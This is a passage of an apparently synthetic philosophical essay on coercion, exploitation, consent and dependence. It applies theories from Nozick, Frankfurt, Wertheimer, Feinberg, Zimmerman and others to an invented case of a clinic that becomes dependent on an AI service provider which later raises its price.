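# Coercive offers, exploitation and consent under dependence on AI

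## Consent, offers and dependence

People accept many offers because they have no good alternative. A patient without insurance joins a drug trial to get the drug; a shop pays whatever commission the only delivery platform in its area charges. Some philosophers think a few such offers are coercive, even though they would improve the person's present situation. Others see them as exploitative instead, because one side takes unfair advantage of the other even though both gain and both agree. Philosophers also disagree about how much moral weight consent to such an offer carries. Much of the literature concerns employers, lenders, doctors and medical researchers, but the same questions arise when an AI system, or a firm that sells one, makes an offer to people who have come to rely on it. The hardest of these questions is whether an AI that never acts on anyone without permission could still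 dominate them, that is, hold a power over their choices that it could use at its discretion.

### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen with her consent is practising medicine, but without it the same operation is battery, however skilled or well-intentioned the surgeon is. *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, by Simons, quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote, "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Philosophers call consent permissive when it releases someone from a duty, and Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) places this kind of consent at the centre of sexual and medical ethics. The patient has a right not to be cut, so everyone else has a duty not to cut her, and her consent lifts that duty for this surgeon and this operation. Someone who signs a contract usually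 also takes on an obligation, most often to pay.

Agreeing reluctantly, or wishing for better terms, does not by itself make consent invalid. In one of Simons's examples, a host invites a dull acquaintance to dinner out of obligation and hopes he will decline. The acquaintance comes, but he is not trespassing. Simons adds that the reluctance must not stem from illegitimate coercion or pressure, and much of the later argument is about what counts as "illegitimate".

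Consent is valid when it makes the act permissible. The usual account sets three conditions for this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives as capacity, information and voluntariness. A delirious patient lacks capacity, or competence, because she cannot make the decision. A patient whose doctor conceals the main risks lacks information, and on stricter views so does one who heard the risks but didn't understand them. Voluntariness requires that the choice be the person's own free choice, and philosophers dispute what defeats it.

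Only voluntariness is at issue here. The people and organisations in the cases that follow are competent, and they understand what they are signing and what will happen if they refuse, as desperate people often do.

Voluntariness, the remaining condition, comes in degrees, and the degree that valid consent requires may vary with what is at stake. Lists of what defeats voluntariness also group together rather different complaints. For example, Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, counts coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage as ways of making consent involuntary. It is not obvious that all four bear on whether a choice was free.

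### Coercion, unfairness and power

Someone who objects to a hard bargain may mean that one party coerced the other, that the terms are unfair, or that one party is in the other's power. Each can be true when the other two are false.

Coercion can occur even when the price is fair and the coercer has no lasting power over the victim. A student advertises her bicycle for 200, the usual price for one like it, and then decides to keep it. A man who has come to see it threatens to break her arm unless she sells. She takes the 200 and never sees him again. She was in his power, in a sense, while he threatened her, but the complaint about power discussed below concerns a position that outlasts any single threat. A threat does have to be serious to invalidate consent. Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that a threat to break someone's windows may be too minor, partly because the victim could refuse and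 claim compensation afterwards.

A price can be unfair even if the seller neither coerces the buyer nor has power over him. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller would accept 50 for his old television and a buyer would pay up to 100. They settle on 75, and both benefit. Suppose instead that a trader sells such sets to everyone for 75 but asks 98 of one shy customer who hates to haggle. The customer has seen the same set at 75 two stalls away, but he pays the 98 because walking off would embarrass him. Nobody threatens him, and he doesn't need this trader for anything. John Locke, whose tract on prices the same entry discusses, thought it unjust to charge a particular buyer more than the general market rate. Someone who holds that any freely agreed price is fair would see no wrong here, but that disagreement is only about fairness.

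A lodger rents a room at the ordinary rate from a landlady who likes her. The landlady may end the arrangement at a month's notice for any reason, and the lodger has nowhere else to rent within reach of her work. The landlady has never mentioned notice and doesn't intend to give it. She makes no threat and the rent is fair, but the lodger keeps her home only as long as the landlady is willing to let her stay.

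The remedies differ as well. The student should get her bicycle back, and the shy customer should get 23 back. The lodger needs a longer notice period or another room in the town, since a rebate or cancelling her lease would do little for her position.

In practice, people mix these complaints up. Committees that review medical studies often worry that paying participants coerces them. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), cite a 2012 survey by Emily Largent and colleagues of committee members, researchers and others who work with human subjects. In that survey, 65% of respondents agreed that a payment is coercive if it gets people to take part who otherwise would not, though almost every wage would be coercive by that test. Agreement rose to 82% for a payment that makes participants feel they have no reasonable alternative.

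Millum and Garnett distinguish two kinds of coercion. Consent-undermining coercion requires that someone propose to violate a person's rights, or to withhold something they owe that person, and that the person have no reasonable alternative. An armed robber coerces in this way, but a surgeon who tells a patient with appendicitis that he will probably die without an operation does not. Refusing may be as dangerous for the patient as for the robber's victim, but the surgeon does not propose to violate his rights. In the second kind, coercion as subjection, a person has no acceptable choice but to serve someone else's purposes that he does not share. Millum and Garnett argue that subjection is bad for him but can leave his consent valid. They treat exploitation as a separate matter of unfair advantage. Higher pay can therefore make a deal fair without making it any less a case of subjection,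 because subjection depends on how bad the alternative is, not on how good the offer is.

Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, concluded that ethical worries about coercion in research are more often than not misidentified, and advised people to avoid the word unless it clearly fits. Millum and Garnett, by contrast, allow that the committees may have noticed a real problem but given it an ambiguous name. That seems the better reading of the 82%. But their account doesn't cover the lodger, because subjection in their sense happens when someone actually gets another person to do something, and the landlady has asked for nothing. Her position is closer to what political philosophers call domination.

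People probably confuse these complaints partly because they so often occur together. In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked around 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate short stories about people buying and selling mugs, from 0 ("not at all" exploitative) to 100 ("maximally"). Ratings rose when one side gained more than the other and when one side had monopoly power. When a story had both features, ratings rose by more than the two separate effects combined. The two groups largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public to unequal outcomes. The study is about how people apply a single word to low-stakes trades, so it cannot show that unfairness and power are the same wrong. It does suggest why a bargain with both features seems so much worse to people than a bargain with one.

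### Dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), a sociology paper, argues that power belongs to a relation between two parties and rests on what one of them wants from the other. The same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another, so Emerson objected to saying simply that a person or group "has power", as if it were a trait like height. On this account, the landlady's power over her lodger comes from what the lodger wants from her, not from anything she has said or done.

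His definitions run as follows. B's dependence on A rises with B's investment in goals that A can help B reach, and falls with the availability of those goals elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. Emerson then equates the two:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

He used the language of direct and inverse proportion but left the exact function to empirical research, so the equation shows whether dependence rises or falls but generally does not give a figure for it. Someone who wants to build a house depends more on a lender the more she wants the house, and less if there are many other lenders. Dependence also rises with the burden of using the alternatives, so an employee with a second job offer nearby depends less on her employer than one whose only other offer is three hours away.

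Power defined this way is a potential that exists even when A is making no demands, which is why the lodger's case belongs here. It becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not do. Dependence also runs in both directions, with a separate equation for each. A's advantage is the difference between A's power over B and B's power over A. Emerson insisted that power remains in the relation even when the two are equal, since each side can still put strong pressure on the other.

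His notion is broad. A child can depend on another child as a playmate, and he granted that mothers, lovers and nations all have power of this kind, so it is not necessarily wrong. Below, "dependence" is used more narrowly to mean needing something from a party while having only poor or burdensome ways to get it elsewhere.

### The clinic and its provider

Most of the argument uses one invented case, with annual figures in no particular currency. A clinic buys an AI service that handles its records, letters and bookings. The service is worth 400 to the clinic and costs the provider 40 to supply. At first the clinic could do the work with its own staff for 100, and the provider charges 70. Three years later the staff and their know-how are gone, so doing without the provider would cost 300. The provider then raises its price to 170, and the clinic agrees because that is far below 300.

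| | At first | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the service to the clinic | 400 | 400 |
| Provider's cost of supply | 40 | 40 |
| Clinic's cost of doing without the provider | 100 | 300 |
| Price | 70 | 170 |

Each price splits the gain from the deal equally between the clinic and the provider, given what the clinic could do without the provider at the time.

In Emerson's terms, the clinic's need is still 400, but its alternative has become worse. The resistance that the provider could overcome can be measured by how far it could raise the price before the clinic went back to its own staff. At first it could have gone from 70 to just under 100, a margin of 30. After three years the margin was 230, and the provider has used 100 of it. The provider already had this power while the clinic was still paying 70 and had nothing to complain about. The provider also depends on the clinic,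 which brought in 30 a year above the provider's costs at the old price and brings in 130 at the new one, but a firm with several hundred such customers would hardly notice losing one.

Emerson listed four changes that reduce an imbalance like this. The weaker party can come to want the thing less, so the clinic might put fewer tasks through the service. It can also find other sources, so the clinic might keep two people trained in the old way of working. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker, which might happen if the clinic became a showcase customer whose good opinion the provider values. Finally, the stronger party can lose its own alternatives. The clinic might join other clinics and bargain as a group, so that the provider cannot ignore a refusal. Most of these changes would be hard to make in time for a contract renewal next month.

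Real contracts are more complicated than the example. *‘It could be $10. It could be $10K’* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospital technology leaders, including Amy Trainor of Ochsner Health, find it hard to forecast what they will owe for AI from Epic, which supplies hospital records software, because the bill depends on usage, the choice of model and the traffic from patients' chatbots. Buyers also do not always accept the terms they are offered. *It’s Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren’t Biting* (Palazzolo) describes large companies renegotiating their annual contracts with the developers of AI models. The clinic could try to renegotiate too, but both sides would know that its alternative costs 300.

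Suppose, finally, that the provider and its AI system follow the formal consent rule, which allows an AI to affect what belongs to a person only if that person has agreed. A clinic counts as a person under this rule, just as it does when it signs a contract. Some proposals in AI safety have a similar aim. For example, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* sets out a plan to protect the boundaries around people.

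The provider has obeyed the rule. It asked the clinic's managers before it first handled the clinic's records and again before it charged 170. Both times they knew the price and the alternative, and agreed. If they had refused the second time, the provider would have ended the service on the agreed date and left the clinic with everything it owned, but by then no one at the clinic could do the work.

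## How threats are told apart from offers

The provider told the clinic that it would keep the service running for 170 a year and would otherwise stop. Philosophers call any statement that one party will do something if and only if the other does something in return a proposal, so a mugger's demand is a proposal too. Most theorists hold that threats coerce and offers don't, so it matters which one the provider made. The wording alone doesn't show which it was. Anderson's *Coercion* (2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company.

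The same entry tells threats from offers by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less, whether that comes from accepting or refusing, with a baseline. The baseline is the situation used to judge whether the proposal leaves her better or worse off, and a proposal is a threat if the outcome she likes less is worse than that. A robber threatens a passer-by because he will hurt her if she keeps her wallet, when normally she could keep it and walk on unharmed. A travel agent only makes an offer, because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, and people don't normally get holidays free. The test is hard to apply when it is unclear what counts as normal.

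### Nozick's conditions

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) shaped nearly all the later debate. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a lecture handout, shows how he built his conditions out of an earlier list by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
2. The consequence makes A a substantially worse choice for Q than it was before.
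3. Part of P's reason for attaching the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for holding back is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely.
6. Q knows that P has threatened this.
7. Q believes that doing A and suffering the consequence would leave her worse off than giving way.

The list mentions only stopping someone from acting, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* explain that it also covers making someone act. In the case of the student and her bicycle, A is the act of keeping the bicycle.

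Several conditions come from awkward cases. A man tells a talkative neighbour that he will turn off his hearing aid if she says another word. She may well stop, but by carrying on she would lose only the point of talking, so by condition 7 he hasn't coerced her. Condition 5 deals with someone who is unmoved by the threat and complies only because she doesn't want to upset the person who made it. Condition 3 is worded to fit an imaginary case in which researchers hold up a man at gunpoint to study how people react. They will shoot him if he refuses to hand over his money, but they don't mind whether he complies. If he does, they have surely coerced him, so coercion can't require that P wants Q to comply. Under condition 4, if Q defies P, then P has only attempted coercion. Most later theorists accept this, but not all.

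Condition 3 also separates threats from warnings. An employer threatens his workers if he would rather stay in business but commits himself to closing if they vote for a union, in order to deter them. He warns them if he would rather close than deal with a union and says so only to let them know. An employer might also intend to close anyway but announce it in the hope of swaying the vote, and the handout marks this case as disputed. The clinic's provider would rather go on serving at 70 than lose the clinic, but refuses to do so in order to make the clinic pay more. Every seller who asks for more than the least he would take does the same, so condition 3 can't show that the provider threatened anyone. That depends on what "threatens" means in condition 1, and Nozick needed a baseline to explain it.

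### The slave and the addict

Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Anderson notes that each of these words can describe either what one would predict or what morality requires. The two usually agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known cases.

A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. If the slave refuses, he will be no worse off than he could have expected, since the owner would have beaten him anyway. The proposal is therefore an offer on the expected baseline, but it is a threat on the moral baseline because the owner has no right to beat or own the slave.

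In the other case, an addict buys his drug from a regular supplier at the usual price. The supplier then says he will keep selling only if the addict beats up a certain man. The addict expected to buy as before, so on the expected baseline this is a threat. But morality hardly requires the supplier to sell the drug, and may well forbid it, so on the moral baseline he isn't withholding anything the addict ought to have. If a stranger who had never sold to the addict made the same proposal, Nozick would call it an offer. He thought the regular supplier also makes an offer, alongside the threat, because people don't normally get drugs in return for beating someone up.

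When the expected course of events differs from the one morality requires, Nozick used whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave faces a threat because he prefers the morally required course, in which nobody beats him. The addict also faces one, since he prefers the course he expected, in which he can keep buying drugs.

Those verdicts seem right, but it is hard to see why preference should decide the matter. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines disagree. But if they always count, far too much becomes coercion. As Anderson objects, customers would like free electricity, so a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Even under Nozick's narrower rule, much of ordinary trade counts as threats. Suppose the clinic's contract has run out, so the provider no longer owes it the price of 70 that it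 expected to go on paying. The clinic prefers what it expected, so by Nozick's rule the provider has threatened it. By the same rule, a shop threatens its customers when it raises the price of bread, which is roughly the complaint in *Coercion: Nozick*.

### When a price becomes a threat

Harry Frankfurt pressed this objection in a 1973 essay. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they were, but he is still only making them a poorer offer. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, describes the baseline that Frankfurt proposed instead, which is how the recipient would have fared if the person making the proposal had never stepped in. The slave owner's proposal is a threat because nobody would beat the slave if the owner weren't there, so there is no need to ask what the slave would prefer. The merchant's higher price is still an offer, since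 his customers wouldn't have his goods at all without him.

If subtraction were the only test, however, refusing to sell could never be a threat, even in the drug supplier's case. Frankfurt therefore added that a refusal becomes a threat when the seller has the buyer in his power and takes advantage of it. In his example, a butcher who asks more for his meat ordinarily just makes a worse offer. He makes a threat if the customer can't readily get meat elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and has to pay an unfair or improper price for it. The demand need not be for money, and the drug supplier demands a beating instead. A man whose magic boots can carry him away in an instant isn't in a robber's power, because he can escape without losing anything. A judge who lets a convicted thief choose between a fifty-dollar fine and ten years in prison does have power over him,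 but asks for less than he fairly could. Frankfurt thought the judge was making an offer as well as a threat.

The clinic depends on its provider and needs the service, but it is much harder to say whether 170 is an unfair price. The price splits the gain equally, but only because the clinic no longer has staff to fall back on. Frankfurt's conditions turn a question about threats into one about fair prices, so his account is less neutral than plain subtraction.

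Later in the same essay, he set a much stricter condition, that a threat coerces only if it rouses a desire so strong that the victim can't help acting on it. His example was a man with a pathological terror of bees who is threatened with a sting. A woman who sensibly hands a robber her wallet acts under duress, but on this view the robber hasn't coerced her. Anderson reports that few others require this. Under this condition, most desperate bargains wouldn't count as coercion, since people usually accept them after thinking them over.

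### Rights and the drowning swimmer

Moralised accounts of coercion build a moral judgment into its definition. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, explains their appeal with two cases based on Alan Wertheimer's. In the first, a private pharmacist charges a man $50 for medicine he urgently needs, a reasonable price he can easily afford. In the second, a public pharmacist, whose job is to give the medicine out free, demands a $50 kickback for it. The man has little choice but to pay in both cases, yet only the kickback seems to be money he could rightly reclaim, because he already had a right to the free medicine.

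Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) turns this into a two-part test. The proposal must be wrongful, meaning that if the recipient refuses, the person making it will leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights. She must also have no acceptable alternative to giving in, which Wertheimer again treated as a moral judgment. Someone threatened with a beating may have no acceptable alternative to signing a contract, but we might not say the same if she were told to commit murder. Millum and Garnett's definition of consent-undermining coercion has the same two parts.

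*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another handout in the series, discusses Wertheimer's example of a man who finds a swimmer drowning and says he will rescue her if she agrees to pay $10,000. On the expected baseline this is an offer, because she would otherwise drown. On the moral baseline it is a threat if he has a duty to rescue her, since he is charging her for something he owes her. Her alternative is death, so the second prong is clearly met, and whether he coerces her depends on whether he has that duty. If he doesn't, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he could demand an exorbitant sum for an easy rescue without threatening or coercing her. He might still be wrong to charge it.

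Wertheimer thought different purposes called for different baselines. Besides the moral baseline, he recognised the expected baseline and one based on how the proposal seems to the recipient. But he needs the moral baseline to decide whether a proposal was wrongful or whether the victim is responsible for what she did. On that baseline, whether the provider is making a threat or an offer depends on the clinic's contract. If the contract fixed the price at 70 for five years, a demand for 170 after three is a threat to break it. Because the clinic's only alternative costs 300, the provider may well have coerced it. If the contract lasted three years and has ended, the same demand is an offer, even though the clinic faces the same prices.

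### Offers that widen options

Joel Feinberg thought an offer could coerce even if the person making it threatened nobody's rights. In his best-known example, from 1986, a child will die without surgery that her mother can't afford. A millionaire will pay for it if the mother becomes his mistress. He did not cause her situation, and before his offer she had no way to save her child. Feinberg called this a "freedom-enhancing coercive offer". It gives her an option she lacked, but it also forces her to either comply or suffer something unacceptable, which he considered enough for coercion. Zimmerman instead counted an offer as coercive when the person making it is also keeping the recipient from something better.

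Feinberg measured coercion by the pressure on the person choosing, which depends on how much she dreads each alternative. He therefore didn't need to decide what the millionaire owes her. Anderson lists some odd results of this view. Someone could coerce a man who is terrified of pats on the back by threatening him with one, and an extremely tempting offer would be coercive if it created as much pressure as a serious threat.

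Feinberg and Wertheimer disagree more about the word "coercive" than about consent. Both thought that consent can be valid for one legal purpose and not for another. The mother's consent may be voluntary enough that the millionaire has committed no sex crime, but not enough to bind her to the contract. *Coercion and coercive offers* concludes that their dispute over the case is mostly terminological, and Anderson suspects the same of the wider argument about coercive offers. That is largely true if, as Feinberg held, the effect of coercive offers on consent varies. If every coercive offer made consent invalid, calling this offer coercive would mean that the mother could not validly agree to the one thing that would save her child.

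### Is the moral baseline circular?

People often say that an act was wrong because it was coercive. On a moralised account, we have to know that a proposal was wrongful before we can call it coercive, so it seems coercion can't be what made it wrong. According to Kiener, opponents of moralised accounts accuse them of making the concept of coercion redundant, being circular, and reversing the order of explanation. These charges are not equally strong.

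The circularity objection is the weakest of them, at least in plain cases. The man who wants the student's bicycle proposes to violate her right not to have her arm broken. That right isn't defined in terms of coercion, so one can know that she has it before asking whether he coerced her. The account would be circular only if the right were simply a right against coercion. On this reply, the threat is wrong because the threatened act is wrong. Anderson, following Niko Kolodny, calls this the "inheritance" view. The view doesn't fit every case. Some people think that a state is permitted to threaten nuclear retaliation even though carrying it out would be wrong. And a blackmailer can threaten something that he has every right to do, such as reporting a crime to the police.

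The charge that a moralised account is redundant is harder to answer. Once we have decided whether the rescuer owes the swimmer a rescue, calling his proposal coercive adds only that she had no acceptable alternative, which nobody doubted. A court that already knows who has which rights can still use a moralised account to classify cases, but the account is less useful when those rights are in dispute, as they often are when one party depends on another.

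Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008) gives the best defence of the complaint about the order of explanation. A policeman makes a robber drop his gun by threatening to shoot him, much as the robber had threatened his victim. If the policeman acts rightly, a moralised account seems to imply that he isn't coercing anyone. Anderson finds this hard to reconcile with the long-held view that states are coercive. The account also makes it hard to explain why the state may stop a private group from enforcing its wishes at gunpoint, even when the group's aims are as good as the state's. The natural explanation is that the group is using coercion. If so, we must be able to recognise coercion before judging whether it is wrong.

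### Coercion as a bad and as subordination

Garnett replies that the two camps are describing different things. One concept of coercion marks a wrong, and helps to decide whether someone may blame the coercer or hold the victim to an agreement. For this concept Garnett accepts a moralised account. The other marks something bad in a person's life, subjection to a foreign will, which can be present even if nobody has violated her rights. This is the coercion as subjection that Millum and Garnett later applied to payments for research. Where A works by arranging B's options, it has three conditions:

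- B acts because she believes that this is her only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
- A has deliberately got her to act, by helping to make that belief true or, if it is false, by helping to give it to her.
- A has some motive for getting her to act that isn't also what moves B.

A rich man who buys a starving man's kidney for $1,000 meets all three conditions for subjecting him to a foreign will. His offer makes selling the kidney the only way to avoid starvation, and he wants a kidney while the seller wants to eat. Someone who gives a stranger a painkiller purely to relieve her pain does not subject her to a foreign will, because both want her pain relieved. A threat can also wrong someone without subjecting him to a foreign will. A customs official threatens to seize one of a wealthy traveller's many neckties, which would cost $110 to replace, unless he pays a $100 bribe. The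 official wrongs the traveller, but the traveller could easily refuse, so he isn't subject to the official's will.

None of these conditions depends on what people owe each other, so subjection can explain why something is bad without circularity. But the concept is broad. A sick man who can reach only one pharmacy is subject to the pharmacist's will, even at a fair price, if the pharmacist is after the money. Garnett can accept this, because the bad may be small compared with the good of getting the medicine, and it disappears if a second pharmacy offers acceptable terms. However, the division doesn't answer the complaint about redundancy, because Garnett still relies on the moralised concept, and so on a prior account of rights, to determine whether an agreement binds the seller of the kidney.

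Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, asks what is wrong with coercion and leaves its definition aside. He argues that coercion subordinates the victim, as a master subordinates a slave. He defines power over someone as the ability to affect what she does, and holds that A has less of it the more he has to give up to use it. In his view, people have a basic claim against being under another's much greater power, and coercion violates that claim by creating such an inequality. He contrasts a mugging victim with a walker lost in a park on a freezing night, who has to burn her banknotes to start a fire. Both lose their money because they have no decent alternative, but the walker can't be subordinate to the weather.

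Lovett thinks two objections nearly defeated this idea. The first is that a mugger may rob the mayor, who is far more powerful than he is. Lovett answers that power at one time doesn't cancel subjection at another. If a slave later enslaves his master, his own earlier slavery is still unacceptable. The second objection is that a mugger who walks past with his gun in his pocket could rob his victim just as easily, but hasn't yet wronged her. Lovett answers that drawing a gun in a public park exposes the mugger to prison and retaliation. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks, and making her do anything he likes adds little to them, so his power has grown.

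This explains why some proposals that widen a person's options seem wrong in the same way as a mugging. In one of Lovett's cases, the inventor of a cure will give it to a dying patient only if he beats up the inventor's rival. The drug supplier's proposal is very similar, and Lovett can say what is wrong with it without first choosing a baseline. But his working definition of coercion covers only threats of violence, which he admits is probably not a good account of coercion, so he has no general test for telling threats from offers. He also has to say that a threat adds little or nothing when the person making it loses nothing by doing so. He accepts this for a king who beheads anyone who displeases him, because telling the jester to be funny or die hardly worsens what the king was already doing to him.

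A provider gives up very little by asking a dependent customer for a higher price. If a clinic can have a claim against subordination at all, then on Lovett's account most of the wrong would lie in the provider's power over the clinic, which it held before it asked for 170. Lovett allows people to waive the claim, as students do when they choose to study under a professor, but only for a time and if they have decent alternatives. The clinic had a decent alternative when it first signed, because its own staff could still do the work.

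## Offers from the party that created the dependence

When the clinic first signed, it could have refused the provider at little cost, but three years later it couldn't. A theory that compares proposals with a baseline therefore needs a date for that baseline. Today the clinic can pay the provider 170 a year for a service worth 400 and come out 230 ahead, or get the work done without the provider for 300 and come out 100 ahead. Compared with refusing today, it gains 130 by accepting. Three years ago its own staff did the work for 100, which left it 300 ahead. Compared with that, it loses 70 a year by accepting and 200 by refusing.

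If the baseline is always the recipient's situation just before the proposal, anyone who can take away a person's alternatives beforehand never needs to make a threat. By that baseline, a man who fills in the village well on Monday night and sells water on Tuesday morning is making his neighbours an offer, because the chance to buy water leaves them better off than they were just before he proposed the sale.

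Moving the baseline back in time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a builder offers to rebuild a house that burned down last year. The owner is worse off than before the fire whether or not she accepts, but the builder isn't threatening her, because he had nothing to do with the fire. Frankfurt suggested comparing the proposal with what would happen if the person making it were absent. This gives the right answer for the fire, but it does so for the well only if we also remove what the man did on Monday, and it is unclear how far back to go. If we remove everything the provider ever did, the clinic would still have its staff and do the work for 100. Refusing now costs it 300, so even an offer to renew at the old price of 70 would count as a threat.

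### Two factory owners

*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) takes up an old dispute over whether employers coerce workers whose only other choice is to starve. Zimmerman wanted an answer that didn't depend on who has which rights. Both sides object to coercion because they think it undermines freedom. He argued that if we first had to decide whether capitalism is just, nobody would still care whether its wage offers were coercive.

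Zimmerman's main case, which he owed to Stephen Stich, concerns an island with two factories, where the jobs are much worse than on the mainland. Owner A kidnaps a worker, leaves him on the island's beach, and returns the next day to offer him a job, without which he will starve. In the other version, owner B, who had no part in the kidnapping, sees the worker's plight and makes the same proposal before A does. Both proposals are genuine offers, because the worker would rather have a terrible job available than starve. Zimmerman also grants that both owners exploit the worker, but he holds that only A coerces him. If the island's wages are unfairly low, both owners wrong the worker by offering them, but A also put him where he would have to take them.

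For wages in general, Zimmerman calls an offer coercive if and only if:

1. when the employer makes the offer, some other starting position is technologically and economically feasible, and the worker would strongly prefer it to his actual one; and
2. employers prevent the worker from having it.

He also assumed that accepting must be better than refusing by some minimum amount, u(accept) − u(refuse) ≥ n, but doubted that anyone could say exactly what n is. For example, he was unsure about a man who threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless he gets $199.

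The first condition rules out starting positions that nobody could have brought about at the time. Feasibility is harder to judge when an alternative would place a heavy burden on the person making the offer. Freeing a slave is expensive for the owner, but still feasible. Zimmerman answers that such burdens count only if the person making the offer merely fails to provide what the recipient needs, and not if he actively keeps the recipient from getting it.

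A person can prevent someone from having something without having taken it away. A slave owner who stops a slave from escaping prevents him from being free, even if someone else enslaved him. Zimmerman also counts some offers as coercive when the person making them did not cause the emergency. For example, someone secretly removes the life jacket from a non-swimmer's boat and, when the boat capsizes, offers the non-swimmer an easy rescue in return for his life savings.

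Taken literally, the first condition leaves a loophole. If A sank the only boat after landing the worker, being on the mainland would no longer be feasible the next day, so A's offer would not count as coercive. Elsewhere in the paper, Zimmerman asks whether the recipient would have had the better position but for obstacles the other person put in his way. That wording closes the loophole and also fits the clinic's case, since its former staff aren't coming back.

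He considered three reasons for saying that B also coerces the worker. The first is that the worker isn't free to work on the mainland, whoever makes the offer. But the worker would be just as unfree if a storm had washed him ashore, and what matters is whether B made him unfree. The second is that a promise to B may be as void as a promise to A, but gross exploitation might void a promise without any coercion. The third is that, according to some philosophers, failing to help a person is as bad as harming him. If they are right, B may be as much to blame as A, but it doesn't follow that B coerced anyone.

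### Preventing and not helping

Anderson's encyclopedia entry on this debate, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports an objection that Lawrence Alexander made in 1983. Employers could give all their capital to their workers. Workers would much prefer that, and employers resist it, so employers seem to be preventing a feasible alternative. Nearly every wage offer would then be coercive, and the account could no longer pick out the bad ones.

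The 1981 paper suggests the reply that employers who keep their capital are only failing to give it away, so what they would lose counts, and the alternative isn't feasible. But it isn't obvious that keeping something is different from preventing others from having it. Zimmerman describes workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steel plant from the conglomerate that was closing it. A study had found the plant essentially viable, but nobody would lend them the money. He leaves open whether the people who controlled the capital prevented the purchase or just didn't help. A factory owner keeps people out with fences and guards. If we call this "not giving" because we think the factory is his, as we probably do, then the account depends on rights after all.

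An editor of the journal made the same point with two cases about a car. In one, a woman scrimps and borrows to buy a car that she needs to earn a living. Years later a man steals it and offers to return it if she does a moderately disagreeable job for him. In the other, she had stolen the car from him, and he takes it back before making the same offer. In both cases he removes her from the position she prefers, but he has no right to do so in the first. Zimmerman thought the first offer plainly coercive and wasn't sure about the second. He added that if people's intuitions conflicted with his account here, some of those intuitions might have to be abandoned. That answer is weak because his account itself relies on intuitions about the island. The account is most convincing when the recipient already had the better alternative and would have kept it if left alone, as the kidnapped worker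 would have.

Anderson's entry also raises the suspicion that an offer nobody can refuse usually comes with a hidden threat, and that the threat is what coerces. The island case can be read this way, since A owes the worker passage home and so threatens him by proposing to leave him on the beach unless he takes the job. Wertheimer's moral baseline leads to the same verdict as Zimmerman's account in that case, without assuming that offers can coerce.

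Several employers may also limit a worker's options together. When they compete, no single employer keeps a worker from better terms, because the others pay the same wage. Zimmerman therefore distinguishes two baselines, one that removes a single employer's offer and one that removes every offer of that type. A competitive wage isn't coercive on the first baseline, but it may be on the second, if workers would do better under another economic system that employers are blocking. Ann Cudd, whose view *Coercive Wage Offers* summarises, locates the coercion in the structure of capitalism, whatever individual employers intend. The clinic could be in a similar position. If five AI providers all charged 170, none alone would be keeping it from a better price, but it would still need one of them.

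In 1983 Zimmerman himself linked exploitation more closely to coercion. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, he argued that the more an employer keeps of the value a worker adds, the more likely it is that employers are blocking an option the worker would prefer. The share an employer keeps may be good evidence of coercion in a labour market, but it can't be part of the definition of coercion, because B offers the same wage as A and blocks nothing.

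### Four ways to become dependent

Suppose that the contract has ended, that the provider asks for 170, and that 300 is more than the clinic can accept. Some theories give the same answer however the clinic got here. Feinberg would look at the pressure on the clinic now, which is the same in every case. Garnett's notion of subjection depends on why the clinic agrees and what the provider wants, so it doesn't vary either. The provider's power, which Lovett cares about, is equally great each time. Frankfurt's answer is less settled, because it depends on how much of the provider's past we subtract and on whether 170 is an unfair price. Three other accounts clearly distinguish between the histories:

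| How the clinic became dependent | Wertheimer | Zimmerman | Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider tricked its staff into leaving | Threat | Coercive offer | Threat |
| The provider priced below cost so that the clinic would let them go | Offer, unless this violated a right | Perhaps a coercive offer | Threat, if the clinic expected the low price to last |
| The provider was simply better | Offer | Offer, perhaps exploitative | Threat, if the clinic expected the old price to last |
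| The clinic foresaw the dependence and chose it | Offer | Offer, perhaps exploitative | Offer, if the clinic also foresaw the price |

**Wrongdoing.** The provider sends the clinic's staff forged notices that the clinic is about to close, and they find other jobs. The provider now owes the clinic compensation. On Wertheimer's account its offer is a threat, because the provider will leave the clinic worse off than it ought to be if the clinic refuses. For Zimmerman the offer is coercive simply because the provider removed the staff. Of the four histories, only this one is clearly forbidden by the formal consent rule, since the provider interfered with the clinic's affairs without asking.

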